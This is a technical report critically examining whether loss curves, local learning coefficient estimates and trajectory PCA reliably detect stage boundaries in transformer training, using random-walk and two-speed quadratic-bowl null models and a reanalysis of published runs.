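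The components are numbered PC1, PC2 and so on in order of the variance they explain. The walk's position along the kth component is a cosine that completes k half-cycles between the first step and the last, and the component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3. The walk goes from one extreme to the other along PC1, while it goes out and comes back along PC2. A plot of PC2 against PC1 is therefore a parabola with its turning point exactly halfway through the walk, and plots of higher components are Lissajous curves, which loop back and forth. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the walk's positions along the components differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines.

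The first three principal components of a random walk explain 83% of its variance. Finding that a few components explain most of the variance in a training run is therefore not evidence that training followed a few meaningful directions.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also compared their random walks with the path of the weights, not the outputs, of ResNet-50 during training. ResNet-50 is an image classifier with about 25 million weights. In the middle of training, the path strongly resembled a random walk, except that PC1 took a larger share of the variance because the weights drifted steadily in one direction. The whole run most closely matched a walk whose steps shrink exponentially. Adding a pull towards a minimum to the walk, as in training, makes less difference than one might expect, because the pull takes a long time to matter in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and those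 directions come to dominate the PCA.

PCA can also produce oscillating components without randomness. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss a paper by the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn, who showed that this happens when signals vary smoothly over time or are shifted copies of one another. They warn that very different datasets can therefore give similar components. The same cosines appear as horseshoe shapes in plots of gene activity, and *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* reproduces these horseshoes in simulated data.

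The date of the turning point depends on which checkpoints the researcher saved. Evenly spaced checkpoints put it halfway through a random walk. With checkpoints evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 50,000, the same mathematics puts the turn in PC2 at about step 11,000. Carroll and colleagues tried both kinds of spacing on their regression networks and got fairly different curves. Wide spacing can also make a smooth curve appear to have corners. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found that an apparent sharp point in an earlier study of induction heads was a smooth bend in their own more closely spaced data.

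### The safeguards, tried on a random walk

Hoogland and colleagues knew about this problem. They write that Lissajous curves "should therefore be understood as the null hypothesis", and that a turning point alone does not establish that an important event occurred. They also warn against dismissing every plot that looks like a Lissajous curve. They address both problems by plotting each component against time. In their models, many of the components resembled those of a random walk during only part of training.

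The main safeguard is the definition of a form, which requires a turning point at the same step in every plot, with the best-fitting circles centred on the same point. An ideal random walk fails this test in only one of the three plots. Halfway through the walk, the plots of PC2 against PC1 and PC3 against PC2 both have a turning point, and both circles are centred on the average position of the whole path. The walk fails in the plot of PC3 against PC1, where the curve is momentarily straight. A noisy, smoothed or unevenly sampled walk might pass within the researcher's tolerance, and finding out how often requires simulation.

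Hoogland and colleagues also check a consequence of the definition, which is that each component at a form should either be at an extreme or match the circle's centre. At the first form in their language model, PC1 is 109 and the centre's PC1 coordinate is 99. At the second, PC1 is −31 and the centre's is −21, while PC2 is 33 for both. The midpoint of a random walk satisfies this condition exactly, because PC2 is at an extreme and the other two components equal the centre's coordinates. A good match therefore isn't evidence against a random walk.

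They also argue that smoothing is unlikely to produce simultaneous turning points in all the plots. This argument has some force, but each of the three components appears in two of the three plots, so a distortion in one component can affect two plots at once.

The remaining safeguard avoids smoothing. Hoogland and colleagues measure the distance from each checkpoint's raw outputs to the point that defines the form, and look for a flat-bottomed minimum. A random walk also has a minimum, but a rounded one. Its squared distance from the average of the path is proportional to (τ − ½)² + 1/12, where τ is the fraction of the walk completed. This falls to a quarter of its starting value at the midpoint and stays within 12% of its lowest value for the middle fifth of the walk. The minimum at a true form is flatter because the squared distance rises with the fourth power of the time from the minimum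 instead of the square. The difference is measurable but would be easy to miss by eye.

Carroll and colleagues say that independent information should ideally support any turning point, and that they trust theirs only because it matches the loss on tasks from outside the training data. PC2 turns at the step where that loss is lowest. That step ranges from about 3,300 for a network trained on 46 tasks to 39,900 for one trained on 724, although all the networks used the same checkpoint schedule. An artefact of checkpoint spacing alone would not move with the training data in this way, so this is good evidence of a real change in the outputs. It is weaker evidence about anything else, because that loss is also computed from the network's outputs.

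### A bowl with two speeds

A random walk can test only trajectory PCA, because it has no loss to reduce and no weights around which to estimate an LLC. A null model that tests the detectors jointly needs both a loss and weights. The following model, which is new to this report, has only two weights.

Let the loss be ½(10w₁² + 0.1w₂²), a fixed quadratic bowl with curvature 10 along w₁ and 0.1 along w₂. Its LLC is 1, one half for each weight, and its degeneracy does not change during training. The network has two outputs, √10·w₁ and √0.1·w₂, and the target for both is zero, so the loss is half the squared distance between the outputs and the target. Both outputs start at 0.1.

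Under gradient flow, at a speed equivalent to a learning rate of 0.001, the outputs after t steps are

0.1·exp(−0.01t) and 0.1·exp(−0.0001t).

The network corrects one output a hundred times faster than the other. The loss is

0.005·exp(−0.02t) + 0.005·exp(−0.0002t).

The Gaussian formula for the LLC estimate, with its curvature sum and gradient term, is exact for a quadratic loss once the sampler has settled. With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, it gives

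0.343 − 0.089·exp(−0.02t) − 0.004·exp(−0.0002t).

| Step | Loss | Outputs | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | (0.100, 0.100) | 0.250 |
| 50 | 0.0068 | (0.061, 0.100) | 0.307 |
| 500 | 0.0045 | (0.001, 0.095) | 0.340 |
| 5,000 | 0.0018 | (0.000, 0.061) | 0.342 |
| 50,000 | 0.0000 | (0.000, 0.001) | 0.343 |

On a logarithmic time axis, the loss drops twice, from 0.01 to about 0.005 and later to zero, and is flattest between the drops at about step 320. The output path is almost straight while the network corrects the fast output, then turns, most sharply at step 500, and is almost straight again while the network corrects the slow one. The LLC estimate rises from 0.250 to about 0.339, levels off, and then rises slowly to 0.343. It is flattest between the two rises at about step 510.

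All three detectors agree on a boundary a few hundred steps into training, but the degeneracy of the loss surface does not change there. The rule that a turning point must appear in every plot does not help here, because two outputs give only one plot.

The last rise in the LLC estimate, about 0.004, would vanish in the noise of a real experiment, leaving a single rise and a plateau. Removing the tether makes both rises visible. The estimate then becomes exactly

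1 − 20 × loss,

which goes from 0.8 to about 0.9 and then to 1. It ends at the correct value, but until then it is just the loss curve turned upside down. Without a tether, a settled sampler keeps no trace of where it started, so the average loss of its samples is the same for every checkpoint. Only the baseline that the estimator subtracts still varies, and the baseline is the checkpoint's loss.

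A tighter tether doesn't remove the false rise either. With γ at 200, the estimate still rises from 0.178 to 0.253 and then 0.255. Varying the tether is a useful check when the gradient lies along flat directions, but here most of it lies along the steep one. Training a copy of each checkpoint to the bottom of the bowl before estimating does remove the false rise. The original settings then give 0.343 at every checkpoint, so the curve gives no reason to infer a boundary.

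The example is limited because it uses plain gradient flow. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so it would remove much of the difference in speed here, where each direction is a single weight. In a large network, the fast and slow directions generally mix many weights, so Adam can't equalise their speeds as easily.

The bowl also cannot produce every kind of boundary. At a constant learning rate, each part of the loss decays at an ever slower pace, so the total never falls faster than it did before. A network whose loss stays level for thousands of steps and then drops, with no change in the learning rate, must be doing something that a fixed bowl does not allow. (On a logarithmic axis the bowl's own loss appears to speed up again after step 320, so this comparison needs an ordinary time axis.)

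### Whether the change of speed is a real event

A defender can reply that the detectors were right, because the network was mainly learning one thing before step 500 and afterwards was learning another, much more slowly. Someone choosing checkpoints to compare would do well to pick one from each side of that step.

This is correct, and it satisfies two of the three senses in which a boundary can be real. The turning point is a property of the run, since it would still appear with fresh sampling noise, different smoothing and closer checkpoints. The learning also changes pace and direction there. But the strongest claim, that the network's internal organisation changes at the boundary, is false, because the same two weights have the same functions throughout training.

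Accepting this reply also means giving up the special interpretation of the LLC curve. If a boundary means only that learning slowed down, the loss curve already shows it, and the LLC estimate adds only a rise that would wrongly be read as a fall in degeneracy. The date of the boundary depends on the gap between the two curvatures, and that gap existed before training began. If the network had many directions with curvatures spread evenly between 10 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, the loss would decline steadily on the logarithmic time axis, with no flat stretch to mark.

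### Building a joint null for a real run

Researchers can test whether detectors agree more on a real run than on such processes by comparing the run with surrogates, which are artificial runs that share chosen properties with the real one but contain no structural change. The result depends heavily on which properties they share.

When neuroscientists use surrogate data to judge principal components, the result depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. *BROAD‐NESS Uncovers Dual‐Stream Mechanisms Underlying Predictive Coding in Auditory Memory Networks* randomises brain recordings across time and keeps the components that explain more variance than any component of the randomised data. Scrambling each signal separately in time destroys smoothness, so a smooth process passes this test easily. By the same standard, a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions would have more than a dozen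 significant components.

*Data-driven denoising in spinal cord fMRI with principal component analysis* uses a stricter method. Its surrogates keep each signal's range of values and its mix of slow and fast fluctuations, but randomise when those fluctuations occur. The null components therefore come from data about as smooth as the original. Outputs during training also have strong trends, which this method handles badly. A better surrogate for these outputs keeps the length of each step between real checkpoints and randomises its direction. This preserves the shrinking step size during training, as in the decaying walks of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein.

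Such a surrogate still has no weights, so it can test forms but not their agreement with LLC plateaus. For the joint test, a researcher could use a larger version of the two-speed bowl, with many curvatures and starting positions chosen so that its loss curve resembles the real one. An alternative closer to the original is a linearised network, which replaces the real network's outputs with their straight-line approximation around an early checkpoint. With squared error, its loss is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the degeneracy cannot change. The procedure is then:

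1. Train each surrogate with the real run's optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule, varying the starting point and the order of the data.
2. Save checkpoints at the same steps as in the real run.
3. Recompute the loss curve, the LLC estimates and the principal components from scratch, with the same sampler settings, smoothing and thresholds.
4. Apply the same rule for how close two marks must be to count as agreeing.
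5. Count the surrogates in which the detectors agree at least as often as they do in the real run.

The learning-rate schedule matters because it is another possible shared cause. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, for example, the rate rises for the first 50,000 steps and then stays constant. Recomputing everything matters because PCA fits its components to the data, so projecting surrogates onto the real run's components would not be a fair comparison. A study of birdsong, *Stratified Palliobulbar and Midbrain Circuits Control the Timing and Acoustics*, correlates brain activity with the loudness of the song. It shuffles the recordings 1,000 times and extracts PC1 again each time before recalculating the correlation.

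The number of surrogates limits how small the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme under the null) can be. If the real run shows more agreement than all N surrogates, the p-value is 1/(N + 1). A p-value of 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 surrogates, and 0.001 requires at least 999. Carroll and colleagues needed three to four hours on a specialised processor to train each network and about another hour to estimate its LLC throughout training. Running 19 surrogates of that size is practical, but running 999 would take a great deal of computation. For an exact quadratic bowl, the Gaussian formula can replace the sampler, but the test then leaves out the sampler's errors.

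Another option is to train the real network on data with nothing stable to learn. In *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, Gogulapati (2026) trained groups of small image classifiers on correct labels, labels shuffled once, or labels reshuffled on every pass through the data. The networks with labels shuffled once still fitted 68% of them, so they were learning something and might have gone through stages. The networks with reshuffled labels stayed at 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes, so they make a better null.

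Even these networks changed in an orderly way. Gogulapati measured how spread out the directions of the neurons' incoming weights were. On average, the spread decreased between the start and end of training in every layer, under all three kinds of labels. A researcher who saw only the networks with correct labels might have interpreted this decrease as a sign of learning. Gogulapati also warns that a common trend can make two training metrics correlate, even after they are converted to rates of change.

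A control of this kind is less useful for testing agreement because its loss does not fall as it does in a successful run, so it lacks the slowdown that connects the detectors in the two-speed bowl. Having few repetitions also leaves little statistical power. Gogulapati had five matched sets of networks, so the exact test for comparing two conditions could not give a p-value below 0.0625, however large the difference.

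Surrogates that reproduce the real loss curve allow a more demanding test, because they already contain its changepoints. The test is whether the LLC estimate and the output trajectory add any information to the loss. Gogulapati ran a similar test on geometric measurements of the weights, trying to predict from the first five passes through the data which kind of labels a network had received. Ordinary measurements such as the loss and the gradient gave 66.7% accuracy. The geometric measurements gave 60.0%, both alone and combined with the ordinary ones, so adding them did not improve accuracy.

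The share of surrogates in which all the detectors coincide near a given step also gives the missing value of s, which sets the ceiling on the likelihood ratio. A lower share raises that ceiling only for the alternative that the surrogates represent. For example, patterns that almost never appear in random walks could still be common in bowls with two speeds.

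## How closely the detectors agreed in actual training runs

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked transformers of several sizes through training. In models with at least two layers, the loss curve had a small bump, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and induction heads formed, all within one short stretch of training. The researchers also recorded the loss on many individual tokens at each checkpoint and applied PCA to those losses. The resulting path turned in the same stretch.

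Apart from the induction heads, these signs are all computed from the per-token losses. The loss curve is an average of those losses, the in-context learning score is the difference between two such averages, and the path is a projection of the losses. A large enough change in the per-token losses can bend all three, so their agreement is little more evidence than any one of them alone.

In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, between LLC plateaus and forms. These come from different calculations and can give different dates, so the gap between the dates can be measured.

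### The dates in two runs

One run trained the language model, which had about three million weights, for 50,000 steps on roughly five billion tokens. The other trained a regression transformer with about 50,000 weights for 500,000 steps. Each input to the regression transformer held eight noisy examples of a linear relationship in four variables, and the model had to predict each answer from the earlier examples.

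The LLC curve divided each run into five stages, with four boundaries. For each form, Hoogland and colleagues gave a date and a range of influence, the period when the outputs stay almost the same distance from the form. The table pairs each boundary with the form closest to it in the 2024 account.

| Model | LLC boundary | Form | Range of influence | Gap in steps | Clearly visible in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
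| Language | 900 | none | – | – | no |
| Language | 6,500 | 7,000 | 6,500–10,000 | 500 | no |
| Language | 8,500 | none | – | – | no |
| Language | 17,000 | 17,700 | 17,500–25,000 | 700 | no |
| Regression | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,800–2,600 | 1,500 | yes |
| Regression | 40,000 | 34,500 | 30,000–40,000 | 5,500 | yes |
| Regression | 126,000 | 106,100 | 90,000–125,000 | 19,900 | no |
| Regression | 320,000 | 168,900 | 150,000–190,000 | 151,100 | no |

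The matches are closer in the language model, where both forms lie within 8% of a boundary, although two boundaries have no form. In the regression model, all four boundaries have an assigned form, but only two of the forms are within 20% of their boundaries. Of the other two, the form at step 2,500 appears at two and a half times the step number of its boundary, and the form at step 168,900 appears at little more than half the step number of its boundary.

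Coarse measurement explains only one of the gaps. In the regression run, LLC estimates around step 40,000 are up to 5,000 steps apart, so the 5,500-step gap there is about one checkpoint interval. The gap at step 126,000 is about four intervals, and the one at step 320,000 is about thirty.

The order of events also differs between the models. In the language model, the range of influence begins at or shortly after the boundary. In the regression model, the second and third ranges end at or shortly before the boundary. A rule that accepts either order is easier to satisfy than one that fixes the order in advance.

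The forms and stages can also be compared by content. A form is a point in output space, so it assigns a score to each sampled position in a text, and Hoogland and colleagues looked at the positions with the most extreme scores. For the form at step 17,700, many of the high scores were at positions where the next token continues a repeated pattern. The induction circuit makes this kind of prediction, and the stage in which the network completes that circuit ends at step 17,000. For the form at step 7,000, most of the high scores were at positions where the next token begins a new word. This has no obvious connection with the common sequences the model learned before that step or the circuit it built afterwards. Hoogland and colleagues did not interpret the regression forms.

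The match in content supports the boundary at step 17,000 more than the date alone would. But the form was computed from outputs around step 17,700, when the network had just learned to continue repeated patterns. Any point constructed from those outputs would probably reflect that skill, whether or not the trajectory turned there.

### Could the matches be chance?

Two marks placed at random among the language model's 50,000 steps would do as well as the real forms if both landed within 700 steps of a boundary, since 700 steps is the larger of the two real gaps. The four boundaries have windows of 1,400 steps each, which cover 5,600 steps in all, or 11.2% of the run. The probability that both marks land in a window is 0.112², or about 1%.

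The choice of time axis makes little difference. On a logarithmic axis from step 100 to step 50,000, with a tolerance of 8% instead of 700 steps, two random marks match 0.9% of the time. The length of the search matters more. Hoogland and colleagues did not analyse forms in the last stage, which starts at step 17,000, although the second form falls just inside it. If their search effectively ended around step 20,000, the windows cover 28% of the searched steps, and two random marks match about 8% of the time.

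The regression model gives a weaker result. Two of its four forms lie within 19% of a boundary. If four marks were placed at random on a logarithmic axis from step 100 to step 500,000, at least two would fall that close to a boundary about one time in eight. The agreement looks better when distance is measured in steps, because the form at step 2,500 is only 1,500 steps from the boundary at step 1,000. Three of the four forms lie within 19,900 steps of a boundary, which would happen with random marks about 7% of the time.

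Chance therefore explains the language model's matches poorly and the regression model's only moderately well. But the calculation tests only for coincidence between unrelated marks, so it can't show whether a real boundary or a shared source of error produced the matches.

The details of the runs rule out some shared causes, including an obvious candidate, a scheduled change in the learning rate. The language model trained at a constant rate of 0.001. The regression model's rate rose steadily for 250,000 steps and then fell, but that reversal is 70,000 steps from the nearest LLC boundary and 60,000 from the nearest range of influence.

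The two-speed bowl doesn't fit well either. In a fixed bowl under gradient flow, the gradient shrinks along every direction, so the settled LLC estimate can only rise. In the language model, the estimate rises by 22.5 during the second stage and falls by 1.57 during the third, so it peaks at the 6,500 boundary. A fixed bowl could produce this peak only through the effects of noise or the optimiser. But lower curvature or a larger gradient would be enough to reduce the estimate without a change in degeneracy, and a change in what the network is learning could cause either while also turning the output path.

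The regression model's estimate falls for much longer, from step 40,000 to step 320,000. The rising learning rate may have contributed by keeping the network further from the valley floor, which lowers the estimate. It can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate kept falling for 70,000 steps after the learning rate began to fall at step 250,000.

### What would have counted against the method

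In the 2024 version, the LLC curve set the boundaries and the forms only added support, so a boundary without a form did not count against the LLC. This was reasonable for the boundary at step 900, where trajectory PCA apparently missed a real change. The model's predictions come closest to simple two-token statistics at about that step, within 0.3 nats (a unit of information) of the best possible score. A one-layer language model reached the same behavioural milestone at step 900, and its LLC curve also had a boundary there, after an extra one at step 400.

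Hoogland and colleagues did not count a form without a nearby boundary against the method either. The form at step 168,900 is far from the boundary at 320,000, and they read it as a sign of a possible substage. When they relaxed the threshold for a plateau, they found four more candidate boundaries on the regression curve, at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000. They then noted which substage each form's range of influence fell in, and said that the forms corroborated some of these substages.

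In the main comparison, a form supports a boundary if it is close to it, but here a form supports a substage if it lies inside it. The substages cover the whole run without gaps, so every form has to lie inside one of them.

Relaxing the threshold also makes close matches more likely by chance. The form at step 168,900 is about 30% away from the new candidate boundary at 220,000. A form placed at random on a logarithmic axis between steps 1,000 and 320,000 would have a 27% chance of falling this close to one of the original four boundaries, and a 60% chance with all eight. The match is also doubtful because, measured in steps, the form is nearer to the old boundary at 126,000 than to the new one.

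This is acceptable as exploration, and Hoogland and colleagues call the substages "possible". But the comparison cannot count against the detectors, because missing forms are tolerated and stray forms are taken to reveal new stages. A stricter comparison would set the tolerance and the plateau threshold beforehand and count both missing and stray forms as failures. With a tolerance of 20%, four of the six forms have a boundary nearby, and four of the eight boundaries have a form nearby, so half the boundaries would have no support from the other detector.

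The threshold matters even for the original boundaries. Where the LLC curve switches between rising and falling, its slope must pass through zero. Where the curve rises on both sides of a boundary, or falls on both sides, the slope may never reach zero, in which case the boundary exists only because the slope comes close enough to zero to meet the threshold. Judging by the net change in each stage, four of the eight boundaries are of this second kind: steps 900 and 17,000 in the language model, and steps 1,000 and 126,000 in the regression model. The closest match in the whole comparison is to the boundary at step 17,000.

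### Boundaries that do not show in the loss

Some stage boundaries can also be dated from the loss, and the differences between the loss and the LLC are informative. Dividing each stage's fall in loss by the number of times the step count doubled during that stage gives an average rate that can be compared across stages.

| Stage | Steps | Fall in loss per doubling | Change in LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
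| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | 0.43 | +22.5 |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.47 | −1.57 |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | 0.40 | +8.62 |
| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | 0.22 | +1.77 |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | 0.42 | +149 |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | 0.042 | −12.3 |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | 0.037 | −44.1 |
| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | 0.045 | +3.56 |

The language model's loss falls at nearly the same pace through its second, third and fourth stages, so this average doesn't reveal the boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500. The pace roughly halves in the last stage, but the average can't show whether it changed at step 17,000 or gradually afterwards. In the regression model, the pace drops tenfold between the second and third stages. That boundary is one of two that are easy to see in the regression model's loss, while the other two are barely visible.

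The boundary at step 40,000 in the regression model comes closest to being marked by all three detectors, but it is also where a shared cause is easiest to find. The loss slows tenfold there, and a slowdown produced all three marks in the two-speed bowl. The slowdown alone would explain the agreement, except for the long fall in the estimate that follows.

The match at step 6,500 in the language model is more interesting because the loss curve shows no distinct change there. Measured per step rather than per doubling of the step count, the loss fell more and more slowly throughout, from about 0.00022 per step in the second stage to 0.00009 in the third. The gradient was therefore probably shrinking, which should have raised the LLC estimate. The estimate fell instead, so the gradient term is unlikely to have caused the peak. This inference is less certain than it would be for plain gradient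 descent, because the model was trained with a variant of Adam. Still, the slowdown that could explain step 40,000 in the regression model is a much weaker explanation here.

### Curvature as another detector

For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The trace adds up the curvature over all directions, and the largest eigenvalues give the curvature in the most sharply curved ones. Early in the second stage, curvature and the LLC estimate rose together. From about step 20,000, the curvature fell while the estimate kept rising. The curvature and the estimate both fell in the first part of the third stage, but from about step 120,000 the curvature rose while the estimate kept falling.

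According to the journal version, the Hessian misses three of the four boundaries. According to the 2024 version, it misses two, although both versions describe the curves in the same words. The count depends on whether one treats a turn at 120,000 as finding the boundary at 126,000, and whether one treats a turn at 20,000 as missing the boundary at 40,000 or as finding the candidate substage at 23,000. Because the count can change while the described curves stay the same, it is a weak basis for ranking detectors.

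For the language model, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) compared the Hessian trace with the LLC estimate in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They found that the trace seems to detect the boundaries at 900 and 8,500 but does not separate the second stage from the third. The two also differ in the last stage, where the LLC estimate mostly levels off while the trace keeps rising.

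The Hessian trace shows nearly the opposite pattern to the forms. The boundaries it finds, 900 and 8,500, have no forms, while the one it misses outright, 6,500, has a form. Each of these three boundaries therefore has support from only one detector besides the LLC. This pattern may be due to chance, since two detectors that each picked two of the four boundaries at random would pick entirely different ones one time in six.

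Wang and colleagues argue that agreement between the Hessian trace and the LLC is meaningful because the measurements are so different. The trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the LLC estimate uses first derivatives at many nearby points. They say this "decreases the likelihood of correlated mistakes". They are right about sampler errors, because a chain that is too short or diverges will distort the LLC estimate without affecting the trace.

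The argument is weaker for disturbances to the network itself. The tether makes the LLC estimate respond to curvature, which the trace also measures, so the two could agree and be right about when curvature changed but still be wrong about degeneracy.

Adding more measures of this type would not help much. Wang and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is closely related to the Hessian. It gave similar but noisier results, and treating it as independent confirmation would count much of the same evidence twice.

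### Separate information or different sensitivity

Two detectors can disagree because they respond to different things, or because they respond to the same thing but one needs more of it to fire. These two explanations have opposite implications for what agreement shows. If a strict detector and a lenient one track the same quantity, the lenient one fires whenever the strict one does, so its agreement adds no evidence once the strict one has fired.

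If two detectors differ only in sensitivity, the boundaries found by the stricter one will be a subset of those found by the more lenient one. Much of the disagreement in these runs fits this pattern. In the language model, none of the LLC boundaries shows clearly in the loss, two show in the forms, and neither the loss nor the forms shows any other boundary. In the regression model, the two boundaries visible in the loss are also among the LLC's four. These results could arise if the LLC estimate were the most sensitive of three detectors of the same underlying change.

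Other disagreements don't fit that account. The form at 168,900 has no LLC boundary nearby. In the language model, forms and the Hessian trace each mark boundaries that the other misses. The clearest evidence is that the regression model's curvature and LLC estimate moved in opposite directions for long periods. No difference in thresholds can explain that, so the two measures must contain some separate information. Hoogland and colleagues think this is because the steepest directions dominate the Hessian statistics, while the LLC also reflects finer degeneracy.

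Detectors with separate information can still make the same mistakes. The opposite movement of two measures over 20,000 steps shows that they can diverge when the network changes slowly, but not how they would respond to a sudden disturbance at a single step. The disagreements make it less likely that one shared source of error triggers all the detectors every time. That gives some reason to hope that the more favourable cases in the probability calculations apply, though it doesn't give a value for s.

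### Repetition with other seeds

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model from five random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the batches. All five language models passed through the first four stages. In three of them the last stage split further, but LLC estimates are noisy late in training, and the researchers drew no conclusions from the split. All five regression models showed the same five stages, with very little variation.

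To see what this rules out, write the date that a detector reports in one run as

reported date = true date + b + e,

where b is an error that is the same in every run and e is an error that varies from run to run. Averaging five runs divides the typical size of e by √5 and leaves b as it was. If e is typically 500 steps, the average has a standard error of about 220 steps. A constant error of 1,000 steps would remain in full, and the close agreement between seeds would make the wrong date look precise.

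If an accident such as an unusual sequence of batches triggers all the detectors in 15% of training runs, the probability that it does so in five independent runs is only 0.00008. But if the cause is something the runs have in common, five runs are little better than one. The five seeds shared an architecture, a data source, an optimiser and a procedure for finding plateaus. They also shared a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, about a tenth of the usual size for this tokeniser. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the small vocabulary made the plateau at step 900 more prominent, because a larger vocabulary makes each pair of tokens rarer. If so, the plateau is a real feature of these networks, but five seeds can't show that it would appear with a normal vocabulary.

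The repeated runs also support only the LLC boundaries, not their agreement with the forms, because the reported forms come from one run of each model. Locating the forms in the other four runs would be useful, because the dates probably vary a little from seed to seed. If a form came late whenever its plateau came late, fixed features of the method, such as checkpoint spacing or smoothing, could not explain the match. A disturbance within each run still could, because it would move both dates together.

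### Repetition with other data

Wang and colleagues instead varied the text used to compute the loss in the LLC estimator, keeping the network and its checkpoints the same. They call the result a data-refined LLC. The texts were simple children's stories, Wikipedia, scientific abstracts from four fields, several human languages and several programming languages. For all but the programming languages, the curves look like the original shifted up or down and still show the coarse stages.

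Some boundaries change between datasets. In the language model's third stage, from step 6,500 to step 8,500, the estimate falls slightly. On the children's stories, the human languages and the programming languages, this fall flattens out. On the other datasets it runs from about step 5,500 to step 8,000. Wang and colleagues think the data are probably not responsible. They had also raised the sampler's nβ from 23 to 30, which they think is the more likely cause.

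If that is right, a modest change in one setting of the estimator moved a boundary by 1,000 steps, twice the distance between that boundary and its form. Such a shift is unsurprising for a shallow peak, because a small extra slope moves the highest point a long way. The shift is an example of the constant error b, so analysing five seeds with the same nβ would not have revealed it.

It also weakens the coincidence calculation. With the boundaries at 5,500 and 8,000 and the other two unchanged, the form at step 7,000 is 1,000 steps from the nearest boundary and 1,500 from the one it originally matched. Keeping the original pairing requires raising the tolerance to 1,500 steps. The windows then cover about 22% of the run, and two random marks would both fall inside them about 5% of the time instead of 1%. The matches still look better than chance, but the original 1% depended on a boundary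 date that was less certain than it appeared.

Repeating the measurement on different datasets with the same network is a limited check, because a disturbance to the weights can bend the curves from all the datasets at the same step.

### The journal version

Hoogland and colleagues left out the forms and changed the title when they published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. In an earlier title, degeneracy "drives" stagewise development. The journal title joins the two with "and", and they leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

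Dropping the forms doesn't retract them. Authors cut papers for many reasons, and the related study of regression transformers by Carroll and colleagues, also from 2025, still relies on trajectory PCA. But the journal version doesn't claim that two geometric detectors agree on the boundaries.

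## Evidence from weights and attention patterns

Without the forms, the journal version's case for its stages rests on other changes in the two networks. Hoogland and colleagues tracked behavioural and structural metrics and reported which of them changed in each LLC stage. How strongly a change in a metric supports a stage depends on what the metric is computed from, since a metric computed from the loss can share an error with the LLC estimate.

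The table sorts the main metrics by their inputs. All but the last are for the language model, whose LLC boundaries are at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000.

| Metric | Computed from | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning score | losses | falls between 8,500 and 17,000 |
| N-gram score | losses | improves between 900 and 6,500 |
| Loss without the positional embedding | losses | separates from the normal loss at about 900 |
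| Bigram score | outputs | lowest at about 900 |
| Previous-token score | attention on random sequences | rises slightly from 900, then mainly between 6,500 and 17,000 |
| Prefix-matching score | attention on random sequences | rises between 8,500 and 17,000 |
| K-composition score | weights | rises gradually from between 900 and 2,000 |
| Layer-normalisation collapse (regression model) | weights | starts before 126,000, ends by 320,000 |

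### Metrics computed from losses and outputs

The in-context learning score is the difference between two losses, and the n-gram score is a ratio of two losses. Hoogland and colleagues computed the ratio by dividing the loss on the nth token of ordinary text by the loss on the last token of the 1,000 most common n-token sequences. A higher ratio means that the model predicts the last token of common sequences better, relative to ordinary text.

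Taking a difference or a ratio removes some shared errors. If a disturbance raises the loss by the same amount on every token, the in-context learning score doesn't change, and if it raises every loss by the same percentage, the n-gram score doesn't change. A disturbance that affects some tokens more than others can still change the scores.

The positional embedding is a set of learned weights that represents each token's position in the text. Hoogland and colleagues set it to zero and recomputed the test loss. Before step 900 this made almost no difference at any of the 13 positions they checked, and afterwards it made predictions worse. Although this test measures loss, it is also evidence about the network's organisation, because removing a component can only change the loss if the network uses it.

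The bigram score compares the model's predictions with how often each token follows the current one in the data. It uses the outputs but not the correct next token. The loss changes at the rate (p − y) · dz/dt, where y is the correct next token. The formula for the bigram score is the same, except that the bigram frequencies replace y. A sudden change in dz/dt, the velocity of the outputs, can therefore bend both curves.

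The minimum at step 900 is more informative than a bend would be, because slower learning can make the score fall more slowly but can't make it rise. A change in the direction of learning can make it rise, but doesn't require any reorganisation. Nothing reorganises in the two-speed bowl, yet at about step 400 its outputs come closest to the point where only the fast output is corrected, and then move away from it. The bigram score therefore supports the claim that the language model began to learn something different at about step 900, but leaves open whether its internal organisation changed.

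A similar metric for the regression model is the mean square of its predictions, which reaches its minimum of 0.1 slightly after the boundary at step 1,000. At that point, the model has learned to predict values close to zero whatever examples it sees.

### Attention on random sequences

For the previous-token score, Hoogland and colleagues generated 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 random tokens and measured each head's attention from the last token to the one before it. For the prefix-matching score, they used 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens in which one token appears twice, once in each half, and measured each head's attention from the second occurrence to the first.

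These sequences have no correct continuation, so the scores don't use the loss, and they don't use the network's outputs either. For a head in the first layer, the previous-token score depends only on the embeddings, the normalisation before that layer and the head's weights for directing attention. The scores are therefore unaffected by several errors that can affect the LLC estimate, such as a wrong baseline, a sampler that stopped too early or an unrepresentative batch of text. They are also unaffected by changes confined to the network's last step, where it turns its internal state into predictions. Such a change could affect all three detectors at once.

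Agreement between attention patterns and outputs doesn't rule out a disturbance to weights that both depend on. For instance, if an unusual run of batches shifted the embeddings, the attention scores and the loss could both change.

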